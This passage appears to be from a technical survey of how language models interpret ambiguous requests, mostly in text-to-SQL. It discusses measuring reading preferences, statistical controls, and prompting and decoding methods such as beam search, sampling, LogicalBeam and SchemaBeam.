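Saparina and Lapata report success on unambiguous questions by type of ambiguity, with both readings combined. These combined figures are enough to rule out ability as the main explanation for Llama 3 70B's results on scope, where 83.5% of its valid answers were distributive. Half of the unambiguous scope questions asked for each reading, and the model answered 90.4% of them correctly overall. The largest advantage for distributive questions that fits this average is 100% correct, against about 81% for collective questions. Correcting for a gap that large would still leave the distributive share at about 80%.

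The attachment results are less certain. The model gave the high reading in 98% of its valid answers, but it answered only 24% of the unambiguous questions correctly. If its success rate were about 47% for the high reading and just under 1% for the low one, it would match that average and produce a 98% share without any preference. A gap that large seems unlikely, since the low query can be the simpler of the two. With rates of 36% and 12%, the corrected share would still be about 95%. Confirming the preference would require the separate success rates for the two readings.

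The correction assumes that a model is as likely to succeed when it chooses reading B of an ambiguous question as when it is asked for B explicitly. This may be false, because an explicit request can also explain how to calculate the answer. For example, "Which classes do all the gyms share?" is a better hint about the SQL than the ambiguous "What activities does each gym offer?"

Xu and colleagues apply the control question by question, checking whether a model that missed a reading computed it correctly when asked for it explicitly. On their own test set, models did so for 72–94% of the ambiguous requests with a missed reading. On 120 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, they did so for 49–66% of the missed readings. Inability could therefore explain a third to a half of the omissions on AMBROSIA, even for models released in 2025 and 2026. A tester can restrict the share to questions for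 which the model can answer both explicit versions. This doesn't require a single success rate for all questions, but it discards the harder ones.

A failure on the explicit request is sometimes a sign of the preference. If someone asks for B and the model answers A anyway, dividing by B's low success rate would treat a very strong preference as a lack of ability. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* contains evidence of this in question answering. After a clarification, models scored higher when any of the original readings counted as correct than when only the clarified one did, so some of their answers must have fitted a reading the user had ruled out. Before correcting for failed answers to B, a tester should check whether they match A.

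Preference and ability can also be hard to separate because they develop together. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares how models read idioms without context with how well they identify each meaning in context. Models that leaned more towards the figurative meaning were better at identifying it and worse at identifying the literal one. The paper suggests that the bias impairs literal understanding, but a model might equally default to the meaning it handles best. Literal accuracy also varied little among the most biased models, from 51% to 53%.

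The control also doesn't show whether a model avoids a reading because the query takes more work. On 61 of Xu and colleagues' requests about ties and counting, 76–91% of the models' valid main answers followed benchmark authors' usual convention, which also needs the simpler SQL. The pattern reversed on BIRD's own questions of these kinds, where 90 answers followed the other reading and 37 followed the recorded one. Neither a habit of following the convention nor a preference for simpler SQL therefore seems enough to explain the models' choices.

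### Choosing what to compare the share with

If the reference is an equal split among the readings, its percentage depends on how the tester groups them. Saparina and Lapata pool the answers "the bank" and "the branch" and compare them with "both", so the reference for the pooled group is two thirds, or 67%. A result of 85% would be 18 points above that reference, not the 35 points it would be above 50%.

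Pooling the answers that name only one reading can also hide a skew. A model that named only the bank in 80% of its answers, only the branch in 5% and both in 15% would have a pooled share of 85%. A model that named the bank alone and the branch alone in 42.5% each would have the same pooled share. Testers should report all three figures where they can.

The other main option is to use people's choices as the reference. Wildenburg and colleagues point out that people have default readings, so there is no reason to expect a model to find both continuations equally likely. They suggest that these defaults cancel out in their experiment because it tests both readings. This is doubtful because they average the absolute sizes of the gaps, and a preference in either direction makes a gap larger.

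A human distribution is hard to collect. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked three annotators per sentence to choose a reading and indicate their confidence on a slider, which they converted into a probability. Three people give only a rough estimate, since all three would agree a quarter of the time even if readers in general were evenly divided. Fang and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment, in which people rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable a sentence was after each story. Someone can give both readings a seven, so these ratings measure which readings people accept, not which one they would choose. The distribution also depends on who is asked. Fang and colleagues compared the models separately with native speakers and learners of English and of Chinese.

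To compare whole distributions, they used a similarity score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the model's distribution over the readings, Q the reference, and M the average of the two. Then:

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(r) × log₂( P(r) / M(r) )

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no reading in common. Its size can depend heavily on the reference distribution. For a model that gives one reading 90% of the time, the divergence from an equal split is about 0.15, but the divergence from people's choices is only about 0.01 if 80% of people choose that reading.

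The divergence works for any number of readings, but it does not show the direction of a skew. A model that chooses reading A 10% of the time is as far from an equal split as one that chooses it 90% of the time, so the shares are still necessary. The result also depends on whether the tester calculates the divergence for each question or for the totals. Suppose people choose reading A for half the questions and reading B for the rest, and a model makes the opposite choice every time. Both choose reading A 50% of the time overall, so the divergence between the totals is 0, although the model disagrees with people on every question.

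### Uncertainty over questions

Many tests include only a few dozen questions of each type, so a share needs a confidence interval. For a simple proportion, Xu and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the usual margin of error when the sample is small or the share is close to 0 or 100%. If a model chose reading A in 26 of 44 valid answers, or 59%, the 95% interval would run from 44% to 72%. If it chose reading A in 43 of 44, the interval would run from 88% to nearly 100%.

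The relevant sample size is the number of questions with a valid answer, which can be much smaller than the test set. If a model gave a valid reading for only a quarter of 44 attachment questions, there would be 11 answers to count. Even if all 11 took the high reading, the interval would extend down to 74%.

Running each of 44 questions five times does not give 220 independent observations, because the same wording and database affect all five answers. Saparina and Lapata ran the open models five times with instructions to write every reading, and for most models recall and precision varied by only about one percentage point. The scores are therefore stable for those questions, but they might not be similar for new ones.

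To estimate how much the share would vary with a different set of questions, a tester can repeatedly draw whole questions at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculate the share each time. Xu and colleagues do this 2,000 times and keep paired requests together. Fang and colleagues use a statistical model that gives each item its own baseline, which serves a similar purpose.

This is especially important for a share corrected for ability. In the earlier example, the model succeeded on 30% of explicit requests for B. If that rate came from 13 successes in 44 attempts, its interval would be 18% to 44%, and the corrected share of A could be anywhere from about 38% to 60%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two figures. Resampling each ambiguous question together with its explicit versions includes all three uncertainties in the final interval.

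## Drawing out readings by instruction

One way to find out whether a model can produce more than one reading is to ask for all of them. Saparina and Lapata did this with AMBROSIA and called it the Prompt method. Their instruction tells the model that questions can be ambiguous and that, when they are, it should write a query for every reading, with an empty line between queries. It also tells the model to leave out explanations and extra columns. The full contents of the database and the question follow. (The Beam method uses almost the same text without the lines about ambiguity.)

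The number of queries is up to the model. Because the instruction rules out explanations, the model has to start on the first query without writing down what the question could mean. Saparina and Lapata also had to ask for the results in one table in every attachment question, because models often split a single answer into separate queries, such as one for the screenwriters and one for the editors, which look like two readings.

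### How each answer affects the next

When a model writes several queries in one reply, each depends on the request x and on all the queries before it:

qᵢ ~ P(q | x, q₁ … qᵢ₋₁)

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) calls this approach enumeration and cites AMBROSIA's prompt as an example. The alternative is to run the model several times, so that each query depends only on the input x.

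Suppose a model's first query is distributive 90% of the time. Two separate runs would give both readings 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A list of two queries contains both readings whenever the second query switches to the other reading. If the second query switches 60% of the time, the list gives both readings much more often than separate runs do. If it switches only 5% of the time, the list gives both less often.

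Switching also changes the measured preference. The model puts the distributive reading first 90% of the time, but at s = 60% that reading appears in 96% of the lists and the collective reading in 64%, so the distributive share is 60%. A share from the Prompt method therefore depends on both the model's preference and how often it switches.

There are reasons to expect both high and low values of s. The model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. In an experiment on finding paths, *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) asked a model for one path per call or for five or ten different paths in the same call. Repeated single-path calls levelled off at 11 distinct paths, and the multi-path calls produced some that the single-path calls never found. But the first query's table names and joins are right for this database, so most of them belong in the second query too, and the easiest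 way to write the second query is to lightly edit the first.

Saparina and Lapata compared lists with separate runs in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, using Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. On Abg-CoQA, which contains ambiguous questions about short passages, the model gave every valid answer to 35.8% of the ambiguous questions when it reasoned about the question and then listed its answers. The figure was 17.9% with five separate runs and 18.7% with ten. On AMBROSIA, the list covered every reading for 3 of 131 questions (2.3%), and the separate runs did not cover every reading for any question.

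The reasoning seems to matter more than the list. Without the reasoning, the list's full coverage on Abg-CoQA fell to 14.6%, slightly below that of five separate runs. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for the separate runs didn't mention ambiguity. Still, it suggests that AMBROSIA's original instruction, which allows no explanations, may have made the task harder.

### What went wrong for Llama 3 70B

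The two queries that Llama 3 70B wrote for AMBROSIA's farm question, "What kind of crop does each farm offer?", show how a list can fail. In simplified form, with all the pairings in one table, these were its queries and the one it missed:

- First query: `SELECT farm, crop FROM offers`
- Second query: `SELECT DISTINCT farm, crop FROM offers`
- Missing query: `SELECT crop FROM offers GROUP BY crop HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT farm) = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM farms)`

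Suppose Hill Farm grows wheat and maize, and Lake Farm grows wheat and barley. The first query returns four pairs of a farm and a crop. The second query only adds the word DISTINCT, and because no pair repeats, it returns the same four. Both queries therefore give the distributive reading. The missing query would return only wheat, the one crop that both farms grow, but the model would have had to restructure the query to write it.

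This reply's recall is 50%, but its precision, the share of its queries that are correct, is 100%. We therefore can't detect this kind of repetition from precision.

For the request about Thomas Newman's sound designs and music scores, Llama wrote four queries but gave only one reading. The first two each returned only one kind of work, and the last two both gave the high reading.

The list worked better when a journalism database had separate tables for managing editors and copy editors. When asked for articles with their editors, Llama wrote one query for each kind of editor and missed only the reading that includes both. A small edit was enough here because replacing one table with the other produced a different reading.

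Averages over the whole test set suggest that repetition was only part of the problem. Llama wrote 2.4 distinct queries per ambiguous question, and these returned 2.0 distinct results. The questions have about 2.3 valid readings each, and the model's recall was 30.7%, so only about 0.7 of the 2.0 results matched a valid reading and the rest were wrong. For unambiguous questions, where one query is enough, Llama wrote almost as many queries (2.3, with 1.7 distinct results).

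Saparina and Lapata inspected 50 failures. The most common problem, at 34%, was a set of variations on one query, which also occurred on unambiguous questions. In 11% of the failures, the model gave only one reading of an ambiguous question. Others had wrong filters or joins (17%) or lacked a step to combine two queries (17%). These figures are rough, because 11% of 50 would be 5.5 failures.

When Saparina and Lapata asked Llama directly whether questions were ambiguous, it labeled most of them ambiguous, whether they were or not. The instruction for that test may have encouraged this by stating that questions can be ambiguous. Llama also usually wrote a second query, so a failure to flag ambiguity doesn't explain why it covered every valid reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions.

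### Adding worked examples

A prompt can also show the model an example of a complete answer. In the one-shot version, Saparina and Lapata added a randomly chosen ambiguous question with a query for each reading. They also included an unambiguous version of the question for each reading, paired with its single query. Another version had one such example for each of AMBROSIA's three ambiguity types, along with a definition of each type.

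| Model and prompt | Recall, ambiguous | Full coverage | Precision, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 30.7% | 1.9% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, one example | 32.4% | 3.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, three types | 35.0% | 3.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 27.1% | 0.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, one example | 31.3% | 4.5% | 49.8% |

The examples helped a little at best. Recall varied by 2 to 7 percentage points depending on which examples the model saw, so Saparina and Lapata did not consider the gain from adding more examples statistically significant. Examples of one type of ambiguity improved results on that type but sometimes worsened results on the others.

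The most surprising result is that Llama gave every reading for only 3% of the questions when the prompt covered all three types of ambiguity. That prompt names every type in the test, which a real assistant could not expect. Its scope example also shows the model almost exactly how to write a collective query, because the scope questions share one database layout.

### Asking for reasoning and labelled readings

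For *Reasoning about Intent*, Saparina and Lapata wrote a fuller prompt. It tells the model to first analyse the question for ambiguity in its terms, scope and intent, then write up to five readings, each as a precise restatement of the question followed by its answer. Different readings should lead to meaningfully different answers, which ought to rule out a second query that only adds DISTINCT. If the question is unambiguous, the model should give one reading.

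They tried this prompt on 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous AMBROSIA questions. None of the models in the table had special training for the task. "Effort" is a setting for how much GPT-5.4 reasons before it replies. The Thinking versions of Qwen3 write a long chain of reasoning by default.

| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Full coverage | Recall, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 45.6% | 8.4% | 78.0% |
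| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 49.8% | 14.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 50.3% | 16.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 14.5% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 46.2% | 18.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 37.3% | 12.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 22.5% | 3.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 16.9% | 3.1% | 25.2% |

These figures measure coverage and do not show which reading a model favoured. A model that gave one valid reading of every question with two valid readings would score 50% recall and zero full coverage, and GPT-5.4's results are not far from that.

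GPT-5.4 covered every reading of 11 questions at low reasoning effort, 19 at medium and 21 at high, so most of the gain came between low and medium. It also wrote more wrong queries as effort increased, and its precision on ambiguous questions fell from 53.2% at low effort to 49.1% at medium and 45.7% at high. Saparina and Lapata conclude that extra reasoning alone does not solve the problem and that models need training for it.

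The larger Qwen3 Thinking model did worse than the larger Instruct model. Saparina and Lapata report that Thinking models sometimes missed readings entirely on AMBROSIA and often got stuck on a single reading on Abg-CoQA. In the table, the larger Thinking model was also much worse at unambiguous questions, where it had no second reading to find, so some of the gap in coverage may come from writing fewer correct queries. The order reversed on Abg-CoQA, where the answers are text. There, the larger Thinking model gave every valid answer to 50.4% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5% for the larger Instruct model, so long reasoning doesn't seem to help or hurt consistently.

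Saparina and Lapata also tested a version of the prompt that asked for reasoning and a list of answers but no labelled readings. Adding the labelled readings raised full coverage from 8.4% to 18.3% for the larger Instruct model and from 5.3% to 12.2% for the larger Thinking model. Writing out each new reading before its query may make the model less likely to copy the previous query.

The small models benefited less from labels. Full coverage for Qwen3 4B Instruct rose only from 2.3% to 3.8%, while its recall on unambiguous questions fell from 58.3% to 22.0%, apparently because the longer format made it worse at writing SQL. Testing this model with only the labelled prompt would underestimate what it can do.

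Labels do not prevent repetition either. Saparina and Lapata trained a model for the task and show its reply to a request for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The reply lists five readings, but four of them express the same logic in different SQL.

### Newer models and separate calls

GPT-5.4's 16% and Llama 3 70B's 1.9% come from different models and different sets of questions, so the gap between them does not show how much the fuller prompt helped. Xu and colleagues provide a better comparison over time, because they used AMBROSIA's original prompt with two models from late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave every reading for 26 of 90 ambiguous questions (29%), and GPT-6 Sol did so for 18 (20%).

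That is a large improvement on Llama 3 70B, but the list accounts for only part of it. On 9 of Sonnet's questions and 8 of GPT-6 Sol's, the main query alone counted as giving every reading, presumably because its result contained the values for all of them. The other queries in the list supplied the remaining readings for only 17 and 10 questions, respectively. Running the same prompt three times and pooling the queries raised the totals to 31 and 24.

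Xu and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Saparina and Lapata, in which the model first lists the readings in words and then writes the SQL for each in a separate call. The readings can still influence one another, but the model has no earlier query to copy. GPT-6 Sol's total rose from 18 questions to 54, while Sonnet's rose only from 26 to 30. However, GPT-6 Sol's precision on unambiguous questions fell from 61.4% to 43.7%, because the method has no step for deciding whether a question is clear.

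With such a step added, the model first decided whether the question was open to more than one reading, and wrote separate queries only if it was. GPT-6 Sol then covered 37 questions and Sonnet covered 32. Their precision on unambiguous questions was 66.7% and 62.6% respectively, higher than with the original prompt. For GPT-6 Sol, at least, a single list of queries clearly understates how many readings the model can produce.

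Models also leave out readings they can write. Xu and colleagues tested four models on AMBROSIA. When a model could answer every unambiguous version of a question, it still gave all the readings of the ambiguous version only 12–28% of the time.

*Probing Ambiguity* tries to make the model switch from one reading to another. It first asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the most likely reading. In the next call, it shows the model that reading and asks for a genuinely different one, and it repeats this until the model finds no more or reaches five. Each reading then gets its own query, and a program discards any query whose result repeats another's.

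The paper compares this with a simple request for several queries, for which it reports a recall of 69.7% and full coverage of 59.0%. These scores are far higher than any in the tables above, but 309 of the 440 questions are unambiguous and have only one query to find. Full coverage of 59.0% is about 260 questions, so the model could have reached it without fully covering any ambiguous question. The paper also reports that the model found at least one correct query for 79.7% of the questions, or about 351. The 91 questions that were only partly covered must be ambiguous, so the model found every reading for at most 40 of the 131 ambiguous questions, or 31%.

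With the separate calls, recall rose to 81.8%, and the number of partly answered questions fell from 91 to about 54. *Probing Ambiguity* attributes the improvement to the instruction to find a different reading. Part of it must have another cause, because recall was 72.2% even when the researchers kept only the first reading, compared with 69.7% for the simple request. The new method's prompts include five worked examples, and it can retry a query that fails to run, either of which could have helped. Keeping all the alternatives raised recall by a further 10.5 percentage points.

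Insisting on a different reading can also produce one that the request doesn't support. One request was for all horror films "and also" thrillers with a budget of 20 million. AMBROSIA treats it as unambiguous because the budget applies only to the thrillers, but the second call proposed applying it to both. Another question was about the experience needed for a job, and the database listed both minimum and preferred years. The first call chose the minimum, and the second did not give preferred years as the alternative.

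## Drawing out readings with beam search and sampling

A tester can also look for a model's other readings by giving it an ordinary request that does not mention ambiguity and collecting several outputs. Beam search looks for the most probable outputs, while sampling draws outputs at random.

### How beam search can lose a reading

Beam search writes several outputs in parallel and keeps discarding the weakest. With a beam width of k, it works like this:

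1. Start from an empty output.
2. Extend each partial output with every possible next token.
3. Score each extension by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
4. Keep the k extensions with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete.

With k = 1, beam search is greedy decoding. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that beam search consistently finds more probable outputs than greedy decoding but can still miss the most probable one. A partial output discarded for a low score at step 4 might have had a highly probable continuation.

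Each score belongs to one wording of an answer, and a reading can have many wordings. For example, two SQL queries may list the same tables in a different order and return the same rows. Suppose a model can answer a request in ten ways, five for each reading:

| Reading | Probability of each wording | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.20 |

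The five most probable outputs all follow reading A, and a beam search of width 5 loses B. Suppose the first token determines the reading and the second the wording. After the first token, the beam holds both A (0.80) and B (0.20). After the second, the five versions of A score between 0.35 and 0.05 and every version of B scores 0.04, so the beam keeps only the versions of A.

Sampling works better here. Each sample has a 0.8 probability of missing B, so five independent samples have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, probability of including it. The samples would also show roughly how strong the preference is, because on average one in five would follow B. The beam's five outputs suggest that the model always chooses the preferred reading, when it does so only 80% of the time.

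Beam search does better with different numbers. Suppose A has one wording with probability 0.97 and a few rare ones totaling 0.01, while B has a single wording with probability 0.02. B is then the second most probable output, so an accurate beam search always returns it, while five samples would include it only about 10% of the time. Beam search therefore does well when each reading has one dominant wording, and sampling when the second reading is fairly probable but spread over many wordings.

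Results for short answers fit this pattern. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) compared beam search and sampling as ways to estimate a model's uncertainty in question answering. When answers were two to four tokens long, about 30–50% of the samples were duplicates, whereas beam search never returns the same string twice. Beam search gave better estimates for these short answers, but its advantage became negligible at about seven tokens. Most SQL queries are much longer, so they can vary in more trivial ways.

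### Logical formulas

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a score they call ZM₅ to test whether models' top five outputs contained both formulas for an ambiguous AmP sentence. They gave seven models 200 sentences of each of the five types. The prompts contained no ambiguous examples, only the parts needed to build both formulas. For attachment, the parts were "the boy saw the man", "the boy saw with the telescope" and "the boy with the telescope", in random order.

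Of the 35 scores, 28 were zero. No model produced both formulas for even one attachment sentence or one sentence with either kind of scope ambiguity. The exceptions were:

| Model | Conjunctions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Codegen 350M | 1.0% | 0% |
| Codegen 2B | 0% | 0.5% |
| Codegen 6B | 3.5% | 0% |
| Codegen 16B | 15.0% | 3.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 9.5% | 4.0% |

Codegen is a family of open models trained on both code and text, and Vicuna is a version of Llama-13B trained to follow instructions. The best score is only 30 out of 200 sentences.

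The zeros have more than one cause. Llama-13B and the smallest Codegen models could rarely or never write either formula correctly, so their scores are little evidence of preference. GPT-3.5's score is better evidence, because it wrote one of the two formulas almost perfectly for attachment and for sentences like "every cow saw a dog", but never produced both. However, OpenAI did not provide the model's probabilities, so this score can't come from a beam search that uses them.

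For the other models, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues blocked any token that would make a formula invalid, so broken syntax can't explain the zeros. They report that the top five outputs tended to be variations on the same formula. Some models did find both readings for conjunctions and pronouns, which were also the types with forced-choice probabilities closest to 50%.

Signs of the second reading appeared even where the score was zero. When Codegen 16B wrote a formula for a scope sentence, its confidence was lower on the opening "for every" and "there is", whose order separates the two readings. A model can therefore have low confidence at the token that separates the readings even when its top five outputs don't include a complete, correct second formula. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that sampling at a higher temperature, or generating the outputs one after another, might have produced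 better scores.

### Database queries

Bhaskar and colleagues compared beam search with three kinds of sampling on AmbiQT. They used T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on Spider. All three kinds of sampling exclude some tokens before each draw:

- **Top-k sampling** keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, in this case 50.
- **Nucleus sampling**, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p, in this case 0.9.
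- **Typical sampling** starts with the tokens that are about as surprising as the average for that step, and adds others until their probabilities reach a set total, again 0.9.

The table shows how often five outputs included both readings. The beam width was 10, and only the best five outputs counted.

| Method | Column | Table | Join | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 11.7% | 21.9% | 27.8% | 15.8% |
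| Top-k sampling | 3.3% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | 2.5% | 7.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Typical sampling | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Beam search did badly at finding both readings, and sampling did worse. Errors explain only a little of the difference. On column questions, for instance, typical sampling found at least one reading 48.1% of the time, not far below the 59.0% for beam search, but it never found both.

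AmbiQT's question about high-school students, whose names can be full or given, also asks how many friends each has. The five outputs from the beam search were:

1. A correct query that uses the given name.
2. The same query, grouped by something that isn't a suitable column.
3. The given name again, with the tables joined on the wrong column and the results grouped by school grade.
4. A query for a column called "name", which the altered database no longer has.
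5. A query for "giving_name", which never existed.

The outputs look varied, but only the first is correct, and none uses the full name.

Nucleus sampling failed in a simpler way. For a question about singers' names, countries and ages, where the country could be a singer's nationality or citizenship, it returned the same nationality query five times. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the model often gave a single token a probability above 0.99. Any token above 0.9 fills the nucleus by itself, so at that step nucleus sampling is the same as greedy decoding, and a reading with a probability of 8% could never appear. But this cut-off can't be the main problem, because top-k sampling with 50 tokens would almost never exclude a plausible column name, and it found both readings only slightly more often. The second reading must usually have been improbable already, before any cut-off was applied.

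Tripling the number of outputs produced only marginal gains, except on table questions, and widening the beam generally lowered the coverage of the top five. A wider beam searches more thoroughly for the most probable strings. If those strings are mostly variations on one reading, a wider beam will find more of them, while a narrow beam may keep the other reading by luck.

T5-3B is an old model, but a more recent comparison also found low coverage. *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* tested three newer open models on AmbiQT and again counted how often five outputs included both readings. Sampling used a temperature of 1.

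| Model | Method | Column | Table | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sampling | 11.8% | 17.2% | 23.5% |
| | Beam search | 10.6% | 17.2% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Sampling | 14.4% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| | Beam search | 16.4% | 23.8% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Sampling | 20.7% | 22.4% | 21.6% |
| | Beam search | 32.4% | 29.5% | 58.6% |

Sampling matched or beat beam search with Llama but did much worse with the largest model, possibly because a better model's beam contains fewer queries with invented names. When a program allowed only names in the database, beam search coverage on column questions rose by about 7 points for Llama but by less than 3 for the largest model.

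The choice of decoding method can change the apparent effect of model size. On join questions, the largest model produced both readings far more often than Llama when both used beam search, but slightly less often when both used sampling.

### Branching only where the readings differ

Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that beam search explores the wrong differences between queries. It treats a query as a string, so renaming a temporary variable counts as much as choosing another table. They first tried to separate a query's structure from its content by training a model to write templates, such as `SELECT column FROM table` for `SELECT name FROM singer`. But the top five templates from a beam search were also nearly the same, differing in, for example, ascending or descending order.

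Their solution, LogicalBeam, forces the variation:

1. A model predicts a plan, which consists of the number of joins (j) and the number of selected columns (s), and then writes a template to match.
2. A program changes one number at a time, giving the plans (j − 1, s), (j + 1, s), (j, s − 1) and (j, s + 1). It drops impossible plans, and the model writes a template for each of the others by greedy decoding.
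3. A second model fills in each template with a restricted beam search. It can branch only where a table or column name is due, and only to names in the database. Everywhere else, it has to take the most probable token.
4. The program pools the two best queries from each template with the two best from an ordinary beam search, removes duplicates and returns the first five.

The researchers also considered sampling the numbers of joins and columns from the model's probabilities, but these were extremely skewed. Changing the numbers by rule ensures that the model at least attempts the alternatives. But LogicalBeam's outputs can't be used to measure the model's preference, because their variety comes partly from the rule.

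The next table shows how often five outputs included both readings as Bhaskar and colleagues added each part of the method:

| Version | Column | Table | Join | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search, T5-3B | 11.7% | 21.9% | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| Templates, then names | 16.0% | 28.4% | 54.5% | 27.7% |
| With varied plans | 16.1% | 28.2% | 62.2% | 30.7% |
| With restricted branching (full LogicalBeam) | 28.0% | 42.6% | 59.4% | 24.8% |

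Varying the plan helped with join and aggregate questions, where the readings need differently structured queries, but made almost no difference to column and table questions, where only a name changes. Restricted branching raised coverage by 12 points on column questions and 14 on table questions. It lowered coverage slightly on the other two types, perhaps because queries with alternative names took some of the five places. The drop on aggregate questions was only six of 101. The split into two stages also matters, since a version that varied the plan and restricted the branching but wrote the SQL directly found both readings for only 9.9% of aggregate questions.

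LogicalBeam also helped on ordinary test questions with one recorded answer. On Spider, it raised the share of questions with a correct query in the top five from 78.2% to 81.3%. This suggests that many of the queries that a normal beam search lists are of little use even when the request is clear.

The method did not transfer well to other databases. In tests reported by *Semantic-aware Decoding*, the released version found both readings for 63.2% of AmbiQT's join questions but for only 3.0% of AMBROSIA's vague ones. It found at least one reading for only 18.3% of the vague questions, so the main problem there was probably writing correct SQL. The same paper reports that LogicalBeam took about four times as long as an ordinary beam search with the same base model.

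The paper's method, SchemaBeam, needs no extra training. Whenever the model is about to write a table or column name, a program raises the scores of names with similar meanings. The increase is always smaller than the gap between the model's first and second choices, so the first choice stays first. For Llama 3.1 8B, coverage of column questions rose from 10.6% with ordinary beam search to 38.4%, and the search took about 10% longer. Most of the gain came from the raised scores, since coverage was still 35.8% without the steps that remove duplicates and block trivial differences.

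These results show that the models could often write the missing query but ranked it too low for beam search to keep. The program raises a name's score for its similarity to another name, whatever the question, so the results don't show that the models treated both readings as equally reasonable. Such a program might also suggest a second column when only one is right. All the test questions were ambiguous, so the results don't show how often that would happen.

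### Why these methods suit SQL better than prose

LogicalBeam and SchemaBeam both rely on the structure of SQL. A database has a fixed list of names, and the grammar of a query shows where a name is expected. A program can therefore vary only the few tokens that might change the reading. It can also run the finished queries and discard those that return the same rows.

Prose has no such list, and a reading can affect the reply at almost any point. A reply to "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" could reveal the model's reading in its first word or only in its third sentence, and there are countless ways to phrase a reply based on either reading.

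Methods that encourage variety indiscriminately haven't worked as well. Diverse beam search, for example, divides the beam into groups and penalises a group for repeating another's tokens. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested it on 50 open-ended prompts from web text, generating ten continuations of each. Only 58% of the two-word sequences in the diverse beam search continuations were unique, compared with 83% for ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. The beam search continuations were also more alike in meaning than the sampled ones.

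Bhaskar and colleagues argue that LogicalBeam could be useful beyond SQL if the plan described some other property, such as the political alignment of a news summary. That seems possible, but someone has to know in advance which property separates the readings. This also limits LogicalBeam on some SQL questions. When a user asks for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the queries for the high and low readings use the same tables, columns and number of joins, and differ only in a pair of brackets. No change to LogicalBeam's plan or to the names would specifically produce the second query.

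### Sampling the same request many times

Users of a commercial chat service usually can't run a beam search, but they can ask the same question again. Saparina and Lapata call this parallel sampling and compare it with lists in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. Qwen3 4B Instruct never mentioned an ambiguity or asked which reading the user meant. The table shows the results of pooling one, five or ten independent answers.

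| Answers | Abg-CoQA, recall | Abg-CoQA, full coverage | AMBROSIA, recall | AMBROSIA, full coverage | AMBROSIA, recall on unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 10.6% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 41.9% | 17.9% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 43.8% | 18.7% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

On Abg-CoQA, the number of fully covered questions rose from 13 of 123 with one answer to 22 with five and 23 with ten. (A single answer can cover a question if it mentions every possibility.)

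The last column shows that the samples for AMBROSIA did differ. The model answered 10 percentage points more of the unambiguous questions correctly with ten attempts than with one. On the ambiguous questions, recall rose by only 3 points, all of it within the first five attempts. New attempts sometimes corrected a mistake in the SQL, but they hardly ever switched to another valid reading.

This may also explain why sampling has a better reputation in mathematics and coding. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts at such problems generally did better than a series in which the model saw its earlier answers. The main reason seemed to be that the model explored less when it saw those answers. A maths problem usually has one correct answer, and a different route to it can be enough. To produce another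 reading of an ambiguous request, the model has to solve a different problem, and independent attempts don't prompt it to do that.

Saparina and Lapata conclude that ambiguity is "not inherently captured in the model's output distribution". Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they sampled with the settings recommended by Qwen's developers, a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. Suppose one token determines which of two readings the model follows. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, a reading with a probability below about 27% at that token will fall outside the top 80% and can never appear. In the example at the start of this section, where B had a total probability of 20%, the chance of finding it in five samples would drop from 67% to zero. The result is therefore compatible with a preference of 75 to 25 as well as one of 99 to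 1.

Other experiments without such a strict cut-off suggest that the second reading is often rare but present. In *Semantic-aware Decoding*, five samples at a temperature of 1 included both readings for 7–9% of AMBROSIA's vague questions. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* drew 200 queries for each AMBROSIA question from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. On average, these contained at most 42% of the valid readings. Some of the missing readings may have been absent because the model couldn't write the SQL for them.

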